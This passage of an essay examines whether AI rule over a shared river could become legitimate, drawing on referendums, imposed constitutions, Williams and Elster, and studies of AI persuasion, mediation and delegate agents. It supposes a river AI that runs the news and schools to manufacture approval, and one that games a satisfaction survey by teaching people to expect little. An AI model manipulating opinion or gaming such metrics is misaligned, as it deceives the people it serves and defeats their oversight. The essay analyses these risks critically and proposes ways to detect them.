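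Many people didn't notice that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of respondents were supporters who said they had grown more positive that year. In 2007, only 13% remembered doing so. So we can't learn much about why people accept an arrangement just by asking them.

The timing of the referendum mattered a great deal. A vote in late 2005 would almost certainly have rejected the charge. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* points out that Edinburgh voted before its planned charge began, and a clear majority said no. The choice of voters mattered too. Some municipalities around Stockholm held their own non-binding referendums, and adding their votes to the total produces a majority against the charge. But only municipalities where polls showed majority opposition held these referendums, so the combined total isn't a fair measure of the region either.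 The upstream town could make the same complaint about a vote across the whole basin.

Still, Stockholm gave its residents a choice that the province hasn't given the towns. The city switched the charge off before the vote, and a no would have kept it off, so residents chose the policy after trying it and then living without it. Their acceptance wasn't permanent or unconditional, since *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support slipped slightly after the government revised the charges.

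### Constitutions written under occupation

Some countries seem to have accepted a whole system of government imposed by a conqueror, a much larger change than a congestion charge. In February 1946, American officials under General Douglas MacArthur wrote a constitution for Japan in about a week. They had rejected a Japanese draft that left sovereignty with the emperor, and they told the Japanese government that it would have to justify any departure from theirs. The constitution became popular, and Japan had still not amended it when Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton wrote about it in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (2008). They expected amendments within a few years, but none came.

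West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 is the other famous success. The American, British and French military governors ordered the Germans to produce it, set conditions and approved the result. But Germans chosen by the state parliaments wrote it. The drafters refused to call it a constitution because their country was occupied and divided.

We remember these two cases because they lasted, and judging imposed constitutions by Japan's would make us far too optimistic. Elkins and colleagues counted 107 occupations since 1816 and found 42 constitutions adopted during an occupation or within three years of its end. These had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. Most ended before the occupation did or at about the same time, and half of the few that survived it were gone within two years. By my count from their list, which leaves out West Germany, only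 five of the 42 lasted fifty years.

Japan's postwar constitution was also less of an imposition than it looks. Japanese negotiators removed an article that gave the state ultimate ownership of all land, and won a second chamber of parliament. They put the text into everyday Japanese, whereas the old constitution had been almost unreadable. The clause renouncing war may have been the Japanese prime minister's idea. Elkins and colleagues compared the rights in the new constitution with those in 63 others from the period, and found that Japan's 1889 constitution was the closest match and the American one was sixth.

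But local content and a popular vote don't guarantee success. Civil war followed in Iraq even though voters overwhelmingly approved the constitution in a 2005 referendum and the rights in it had very little in common with those in the American constitution, which ranked 176th out of 191 for similarity. Iraq's constitution has still outlasted the American withdrawal of 2011, which is better than Elkins and colleagues feared. Afghanistan's, adopted in 2004 after the American invasion, lasted until the Taliban took power in 2021 as foreign troops left.

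Elkins and colleagues think an imposed constitution survives if it becomes self-enforcing, meaning even those who lose under it would rather keep it than risk negotiating a new one. In Japan, the left wanted to keep the constitution's ban on war and the right wanted to keep the emperor. Citizens also have to be willing to defend the rules. In 1960, Prime Minister Kishi pushed a security treaty through parliament while the opposition was absent. Thousands protested, and he resigned.

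An outside enforcer can prevent such habits from forming. After the Spanish-American War, the United States reserved the right to intervene in Cuba if its democracy failed. Cuban factions then refused to compromise because each hoped to get the Americans to intervene on its side. Similarly, if the river AI settles every dispute by closing a sluice, the towns could put their effort into winning it over and have little reason to reach agreements with each other.

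An arrangement's long survival under an enforcer is also weak evidence that people accept it. Hungary's constitution of 1949 and Poland's of 1952 each lasted about forty years under Soviet power, and neither lasted long without it. We know this only because the Soviet Union withdrew. If an AI ruled permanently, nobody could observe whether its arrangements would last without it.

The American and Japanese governments both hid the American authorship of Japan's constitution. MacArthur wanted the other Allies to think it was Japanese, and the Japanese government wanted to avoid humiliation. The minister who steered it through parliament kept up the pretence, much as Rousseau's founders credited their laws to the gods. When the truth came out some years later, conservatives attacked the constitution more fiercely, but the public went on supporting it. That later support is much better evidence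 of acceptance than parliament's original vote.

### Acceptance produced by power

Bernard Williams explained why some acceptance shouldn't count. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005), he argued that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and the conditions of cooperation. A ruler who does this by terrorising people has only replaced one problem with another. To be legitimate, a state must therefore be able to explain to each person it coerces how its rule differs from mere domination. Sparta had no such explanation for the helots, the people it held in subjection, and in one period its officials formally declared war on them on taking office.

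Power alone can't supply this justification. Neither can silence, because people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise", as Williams puts it in a passage quoted in *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015). Williams therefore added what he called the critical theory principle. As Aytac (2022) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, people's acceptance of a justification for a coercive power does not count under this principle if that same power produced the acceptance. If a state brainwashes people into thinking it is legitimate, their belief is no evidence that it is. Treating it as evidence would be circular, because the state would be using its power to justify that power.

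Williams also described how someone might apply the principle to her own beliefs. If she discovers that she accepts a claim only because somebody's power made her accept it, she no longer has a reason to believe it. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, reads Williams as asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force.

Aytac objects that Williams's principle excludes too much. People may support a state because they identify with its power over *others*, as nationalists sometimes do. The state's power produces their acceptance without coercing them, so Aytac doesn't think it dominates them. Similarly, the lower towns might come to love the AI partly because they enjoy seeing it stand up to the upstream town. Williams's principle would discount their support, although the AI has done nothing to their minds. Aytac may be right that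 the lower towns aren't dominated, but the upstream town is the one that needs a justification, and its neighbours' enjoyment doesn't provide one.

### Sour grapes

People can also adapt to power without anyone trying to change their minds. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences. People with such preferences stop wanting something because they can't have it, through a process they don't control or notice. Elster argued against utilitarianism that if people's wants have shrunk to fit what is available, satisfying those wants is a poor measure of whether a society treats them well. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, similarly argue that people find an outcome more desirable as it becomes more likely.

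Suppose the upstream farmers give up their orchards for lack of water, and ten years later say that they never liked growing fruit. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- They may have learned something. Having tried other crops, they know that they prefer them.
- They may have deliberately trained themselves to want what they could have, as the Stoics advised. Elster thought this was compatible with autonomy.
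- They may be like the fox.

Giving the water back would help to tell these apart. The fox would want the grapes again if someone lowered the branch, but farmers who had learned that they prefer other crops would probably keep growing them. Similarly, people who have lived under an AI for fifty years may say they don't want to govern themselves, but this counts for much more if they could start next year.

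### Good harvests and good publicity

We can tell the story of the upstream town in two ways to see which kinds of approval should count. The town has 1,000 adults. At the start, 100 of them approve of the AI, and ten years later 700 do.

In the first version, the AI's forecasts are so good that farmers know what to plant and when. Harvests recover even with less water, and people change their minds because they can see the results in their fields.

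In the second version, harvests stay poor, but the province has also put the AI in charge of the local news and of school lessons about the river. The AI runs stories about grateful families downstream, plays down crop failures and answers farmers' complaints with great charm.

Read literally, Williams's principle may exclude both versions, because the AI's power also produced the good harvests. But in the first version the AI changed the fields and left people to judge them, while in the second it changed how people judged. A better test is whether the town's approval would have fallen if the AI had governed badly.

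We can partly observe this. Suppose the AI misjudges the snowmelt one spring, and a third of the town's crops fail. Approval might drop from 700 to 450 in the first version, but only to 690 in the second, because the news blames the farmers. This test doesn't require people to know why they hold their opinions, which is useful because people in Stockholm were bad at remembering that they had changed theirs.

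Steady approval in a single bad year proves little, because people could reasonably forgive one bad year after ten good ones. They might also blame the AI for a drought that no one could have managed better. For the test to work, someone the AI doesn't control has to measure both the harvests and the town's opinions, which the old panel could have done if the province hadn't dissolved it.

Rationalisation falls between the two versions. If the farmers approve of the AI only because they have stopped imagining alternatives, nobody has deceived them. But they would have come to approve of a worse ruler in the same way, so their approval does little to legitimise the AI's rule. The same may be true of the Stockholm residents who came to like the congestion charge while believing it did nothing, although they, unlike the farmers, could have voted it out.

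Even approval that passes the test doesn't justify what the province did ten years earlier. If a surgeon operates on a patient who has refused, and she is later glad of it, the surgeon still had no right to operate. Her gladness may be a good reason to forgive him, but neither he nor the next surgeon can rely on it in advance. Eliasson raises this problem about policies in general: if it were enough that voters would approve afterwards, planners could justify all sorts of paternalism.

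The approval might still matter from now on. Stilz, who grounds a state's claim to rule partly in its people's willing cooperation, could say the AI's rule became legitimate once the town freely supported it. A consent theorist would also want the town to have a real option to refuse, since approving of something isn't the same as agreeing to it.

### How far can an AI move opinion?

The second version of the story assumes that an AI could change the minds of 600 people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) gives some reason to think it could. In the study, AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

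Covert persuasion seems to be much harder. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

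This is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, but a ruler would have far more time. The result doesn't show whether the effect would build up, level off or fade, but if opinion kept moving by 1 point every eight weeks, it would move by 6.5 points in a year and 65 in ten. A ruler could also control the news, the schools and the alternatives people hear about, which one chatbot can't do. The ruler might not even need to argue. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction.

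The large effect of open persuasion is a harder problem for Williams's principle, because the principle is about *coercive* power. He counted indoctrination as coercive, and Aytac explains that a state can indoctrinate children through compulsory schooling only because it can force them to attend. But nobody has to talk to a chatbot. If the river AI explains its shares to any farmer who asks, and convinces nearly all of them, it has coerced nobody. Williams accepted that the ability to justify oneself may be a kind of power, but he denied that it is merely the power to coerce.

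An AI might also shape people's opinions without intending to. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that people adapt to AI systems once they are in use, but that developers mostly train the systems as if the world would stay the same. In one of their examples, junior radiologists learn to read scans from an AI's annotations while senior ones lose practice. The doctors increasingly confirm whatever the AI suggests, and the AI learns from their confirmations. Their agreement then looks like evidence that the AI is right, even though the AI partly produced it.

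Approval could work the same way. Suppose the province trains the river AI to score well on an annual satisfaction survey. The AI can raise its score by improving the shares or by changing what satisfies people, and the results won't show which it did. Over time it might teach the townspeople to expect very little, because people with low expectations give better ratings.

Trivedi and colleagues add that cooperation needs legitimacy, because people who see an arrangement as illegitimate will resist, evade or withdraw from it. This gives an AI's developers a practical reason to care what people think of it. But the argument requires only *perceived* legitimacy, which an AI that was good enough at managing perceptions could gain without having any right to rule.

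### If every value comes from some power

A defender of the AI could reply that power shapes everyone's values. Parents, schools, churches and governments shaped all of us before we could object. Democracies teach children to believe in democracy, and most of them grow up to do so. If acceptance produced by power doesn't count, no government has ever had acceptance that counts, and it would be unfair to hold an AI to that standard.

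This is right about where values come from, and it rules out any simple division between shaped values and authentic ones. But Williams discounted a belief only if power was the sole reason for holding it. A German pupil may first hear from a state-funded teacher that the Basic Law is a good constitution. She can also hear her grandparents complain about it, read foreign newspapers, join a party that wants to change it and see how the country is doing. If the government began to fail badly, she would probably find out and could help vote it out. We can still distinguish influences that leave people able to notice a ruler's failures and act on them from influences that don't, though the difference is a matter of degree and some democracies do much worse than others.

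An extremely persuasive AI could blur even this distinction. It might leave every newspaper open and every critic free, and still win each argument. The upstream town would have heard both sides and firmly sided with the AI, but we wouldn't know whether the AI had won because it was right or because it was good at arguing.

The towns could test this by picking two groups of residents at random and having the AI argue for its shares to one group and against them to the other. If it moved each group 20 points in the direction it argued, that would show only that it was persuasive. If it could move people only towards its own shares, that would be some evidence that the arguments for them were better. However, the AI could deliberately argue badly against its own shares, so the towns would need a second AI, just as capable and with no interest in the result, to make the opposing case.

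## Can a superior intelligence decide well and leave people the authors?

So far, the AI has chosen the shares and the towns have at best accepted them afterwards. It could instead help the towns reach their own agreement, take its values from them, or deal with software that represents each resident. Of these options, people do the most when the AI mediates and the least when software represents them. Some philosophers also propose that humanity postpone irreversible choices until it has worked out what it values.

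### A mediator that drafts for the group

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested on more than 5,000 people in the UK. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works as follows:

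1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system then selects drafts as if it were counting votes in a ranked-choice election.
4. The people rank the selected drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
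5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. The people rank these too, and finally choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

In 75 groups, the researchers trained one member to act as a mediator and offered a bonus for winning statements. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

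The process also increased agreement within groups. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, and this gap grew by about 8 percentage points. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. But it seemed to rise just as much when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general.

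The upstream town would want to know how minorities fare with the machine. On average, people in the minority made up 29% of a group, and their opinions got 29% of the weight in the first statement and 36% after the criticisms. Despite this extra weight, opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority: the majority grew in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

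The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The dispute over the river is probably more like Brexit, since every town knows which side it is on.

#### What everyone can agree on

All four towns might endorse a statement that the river should serve everyone fairly and that households come first, but they would still disagree about who should lose a fifth of their water. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, studied this problem on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. They compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement, and concluded that statements representing everyone well tend to be too vague to act on. However, this trade-off was sharp in the ratings of only one of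 the two AI models that judged the statements. The other rated the most specific statement almost as representative as the best one.

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't argue for organising deliberation to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without sharing every view in it.

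The designers also have more influence than the voting suggests. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the second model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. It adds that designers could change the counting rule to amplify minority voices. If the province built the mediator, it could tilt the drafts towards the lower towns before anyone voted.

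#### Would people turn up?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, had 1,850 Germans read descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, randomly varying whether a human or an AI did each task. People who read about an AI doing the task were less interested in taking part, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and expected a slightly worse discussion. They particularly disliked AI summarising and organising arguments, which is much of what the Habermas Machine does, but they didn't mind it checking facts.

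These people only read about AI. Tessler and colleagues' participants used it, and they liked the results even though they knew an algorithm had written the statements. But they had already agreed to take part. In the German study, people who saw great benefits and few risks in AI were about as willing to join either kind of deliberation, while the use of AI put sceptics off. If the sceptics on the river stayed at home, the mediator might find common ground among people who already trusted it.

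If the towns do write the opinions, criticise the drafts and vote on the result, Lovett and Zuehl could say they authored their shares. Pettit could accept the arrangement too, as long as the towns can reject every draft and dismiss the mediator. The search for terms that everyone can endorse is also close to what Rawls and Estlund want. A consent theorist would still ask whether the outvoted town had agreed to be bound by the vote.

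An instrumentalist has the most reason to be disappointed by the Habermas Machine, because it looks for what people will endorse, whether or not it is wise. It also doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. The AI could add its flow forecasts, which would help a great deal without taking the decision away from anyone. But if the AI also supplied the arguments and chose which options to discuss, the towns might ratify its plan in their own words.

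### Asking the public what an AI should value

People who can't take part in every decision could still choose the values an AI applies, and developers have tried small versions of this. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained a model on the principles that won enough support. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own list. The model trained on the public's principles was roughly as capable as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed less social bias.

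In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to rank AI answers to contested questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI made some changes to the document and declined or postponed others.

In both cases, the company chose the participants and the questions, then decided what to do with the answers. Anthropic treated the public's model as research and didn't replace its own model with it, although it later gave Claude a principle about respecting disabled people's rights that came from the exercise. In Hobbes's terms, the public gave the companies counsel, not commands. Counsel can still improve an AI's values, since the public may notice something the company has overlooked. But it gives the public no power when the company disagrees, which is when the public needs power.

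Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gain power by methods widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or other checks constrain it, and whether its holders act openly. The document says that Anthropic has the final say over Claude's oversight because current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude, not because the company is especially wise.

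This is much closer to Weber's legal authority than to Raz's service conception. By the constitution's own standards, Anthropic does well on openness, because anyone can read the document, and less well on accountability. Governments can regulate the company and users can switch to a competitor, but neither users nor the wider public can vote to amend the constitution.

The towns could go further and choose 100 residents by lot to set the AI's principles, with the province promising to accept the result. Suppose the residents decide that households come before orchards and that long use of the river should carry some weight. The AI must then decide how much. The upstream town might lose a fifth of its water if the weight is small and none if it is larger, so the AI would still be settling the main dispute.

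The residents could return each year to see how the AI had applied their principles, and overrule it if they disagreed. This would largely satisfy Pettit. The towns would then have authored the AI's aims, though not each year's shares. Someone who believes that only consent can justify rule would object that the 100 can't consent on behalf of everyone else. Rawls's condition may not be met either, because a reasonable minority may still be able to reject a principle that wins a large majority.

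### Sending an AI in your place

Voters usually have to choose between bundles of policies, because each candidate offers many at once. In 2018, César Hidalgo introduced the idea of *augmented democracy*, in which each citizen would have a software agent, sometimes called a digital twin, that could represent her on each policy separately.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes a test, first published in 2024, of whether agents can predict what people want. During Brazil's 2022 election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than assuming that left-wing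 people prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing people prefer Bolsonaro's.

These agents were less personal than the word "twin" suggests. The models worked only from details like a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, so two people with the same description would get the same agent. Today's models are much more capable, and one that had interviewed each person should do better.

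The errors were also uneven. All six of the main models predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than non-graduates. Uneven errors can reverse a result. Suppose 480 people on the river support a plan and 520 oppose it, and the agents vote correctly for 80% of the supporters but only 70% of the opponents. The plan then gets 384 votes from supporters' agents and 156 mistaken votes from opponents' agents, so it passes by 540 to 460 although most people oppose it.

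#### Who checks the agents?

On Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues run, each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions, write an opinion and rank possible group statements while the user is away. Users can correct anything it does, and they get a weekly email request to look at one of its actions.

Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Correcting an agent changes only what it does in future, so the user has to find and fix its past contributions one by one.

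Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Still, it suggests that an agent may fill the gaps in its notes with the model's own views. If this happened on the river, hundreds of agents could appear to agree about the marshes even though most of their users had never thought about them.

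#### How people rate their representatives

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget between priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three methods and rated them out of ten:

| Method | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Join a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Be interviewed by an agent, which then joins the discussion | 6.9 |
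| Be interviewed by a single AI, which then writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

According to the paper, having an agent recovered 68% of the satisfaction people lost when they gave their views to a single AI instead of joining in. That figure fits a separate satisfaction questionnaire, but on the ratings above, agents recovered only about half of the loss. They did better on fairness, where they closed 82% of the gap and the remaining difference could have been chance.

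Participants generally thought their agents represented them accurately. Differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part themselves. This is some evidence that people want more from a decision than having their views stated correctly, as defenders of authorship would expect. One participant wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion". But joining a discussion may also be more interesting than handing it over, and the budgets had no real consequences.

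Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people. Agents had more influence on the budget when they were instructed to write more or cooperate less. Their influence also depended on the underlying model. A town whose residents could afford better agents, or knew how to instruct them, might therefore get more water even if every resident had exactly one agent.

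### Is a perfect prediction of my vote my vote?

Suppose better models remove all these errors. On the morning of a vote about the shares, an AI correctly predicts how every resident would vote. The province cancels the vote and announces the predicted result. The towns get the shares they would have chosen, so an instrumentalist has no objection.

But nobody has voted, and an accurate prediction of a vote isn't a substitute for one. Voting, like giving permission, is something a person does. If I know for certain that you would lend me your car, I still don't have your permission to take it.

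The residents arguably influenced the result, because the AI would have announced something else if they had wanted something else. But that doesn't mean they made the decision, just as a shopkeeper's customers don't manage the shop when she stocks what they will want.

Telling the agent to vote as I would makes a big difference, because its vote is then mine in roughly the way a proxy's is. But Slater would want me to renew the instruction regularly and know what the agent is doing with it, and the Habermolt figures suggest that many people wouldn't bother.

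An AI that predicts my vote also has to choose whether to predict it as it is now or as it would be after a discussion. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people who joined a discussion changed their own budgets by an average of 15 percentage points. A prediction of what I would choose now leaves out anything I might learn from other people, but to predict what I would choose after a discussion, the AI has to decide whom I would have talked to.

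The towns also couldn't know that the predictions were perfect if they never voted. They could let the agents vote on everything, then pick one decision in ten at random and vote on it themselves. This would reveal which groups the agents misrepresented and keep people in the habit of deciding.

#### A compass or an order

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer interviews a single citizen and then works out who should govern the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, use the story to introduce a warning against letting AI's findings bind people. They think AI can help people see what they have in common and reflect on their own views, but that its findings should serve only as a guide.

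Their reason is that no single collective will exists for a machine to find. Every method of measuring public will relies on assumptions. Polls rely on the assumption that a sample can represent everyone, and some online platforms rely on the assumption that a statement represents a group if people who otherwise disagree endorse it. If we treat either result as *the* will of the people, we hide the choices that went into it. Politicians could also use the result to justify something they had already decided to do.

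This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself rule out binding results. Elections also depend on assumptions, and the same voters can elect a different winner under a different voting system. We still treat the result as binding, largely because people know the rules in advance, cast the votes themselves and can remove the winner later. An AI's finding could have some of the same standing if the towns had agreed to the method and could reject the result.

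The residents also need binding shares of the river by spring, which a compass can't supply. The agents could produce a draft for the residents to vote on. That use of AI is compatible with all five positions, since it leaves open who has the right to make the final decision. If the agents' result took effect automatically, people who had sent an agent and could withdraw it might count as having consented, but people who had never sent one would be bound by a result that other people's software produced.

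### The long reflection

The towns can correct this year's shares next spring, but they can't easily restore a marsh once they have drained it. Humanity may face much larger choices that are hard to reverse, such as what to do with the resources of other star systems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that once we have reduced the risk of destroying ourselves to an acceptable level, we should spend a long time working out what is valuable before making such choices. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects suggestions for how long this might take, ranging from centuries to millions of years.

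EA Forum also records the objection that making humanity safe would probably require irreversible decisions about global government, settling space and enhancing human minds, which are among the questions people were supposed to reflect on first. A republican objection is that someone would need more power than any government has ever had to stop anyone, for thousands of years, from seizing distant resources, and the people doing the reflecting would have to keep control of that power.

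A much shorter reflection would make both problems easier. Adelstein says in *For A Deep Reflection* that Ord didn't intend his proposal to be exact, and that a similar reflection needn't take long once AI can do huge amounts of intellectual work.

#### Learning and becoming

Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that some people now seriously consider a reflection of weeks or months. He thinks they are combining two processes:

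- *Learning* means forming more accurate beliefs about matters of fact. AI could speed this up enormously. People would understand the results more slowly, but they could defer to the AI at once, and Torges expects that many would.
- *Becoming* means changing what one values and how one decides. Torges thinks this requires experience and practice, and so takes place at the pace of a human life.

Suppose the AI tells an upstream farmer that after ten years of reflection she would care more about the marshes than about her orchard. Even knowing this, she still cares more about the orchard. A different kind of reflection might have led her to different values, and no fact settles which kind she should trust. If she hands the decision to an AI, she first has to choose whether it will follow her present values or the ones she might come to have.

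Torges also considers the case where the AI predicts her actual choice and tells her what it will be. The prediction has to remain true after she hears it. Either she would have made that choice anyway, or hearing the prediction made her choose it, in which case the prediction decided for her. That last conclusion does not seem to follow. Hearing that she will probably end up protecting the marshes might lead her to ask why, and she might find the answer convincing. She would then have changed her mind for a reason, and sooner than she would have otherwise.

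His main point still holds. Even if coherent extrapolated volition correctly predicted where people's reflection would lead, they would not yet hold those values. But Torges doesn't show that coming to hold new values always takes decades, and people sometimes change what they care about after one illness or conversation. His argument also doesn't justify the original ten thousand years, because if a change of values takes half a lifetime, a society might need a few generations for it.

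Torges thinks AI can still help as a mentor, coach or friend, if we learn to tell which influences serve us and which undermine us. That may be difficult when the mentor is far more capable than we are. The similar opinions on Habermolt suggest that if billions of people reflected with the help of a few AI models and came to agree, we might not know whether they had discovered something or picked up the models' views.

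A long reflection fits the fifth position best, because people would do the valuing themselves. It might also be justifiable to people with very different values, since keeping options open lets all of them go on arguing. Those who think delay is itself a disaster could reasonably object. An instrumentalist would weigh what would be lost by waiting against the chance of better values at the end. Actual consent looks impossible, because some people would want to act now and most of those affected would not yet have been born.

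The towns could use the idea on a smaller scale. They might let the AI set shares, which they could reverse each spring, but forbid it to drain the marshes until the residents have made up their own minds. They would still have to decide how long to wait. Torges calls the length of the reflection a choice, and if the AI made that choice for them, it would settle part of what they were reflecting on.
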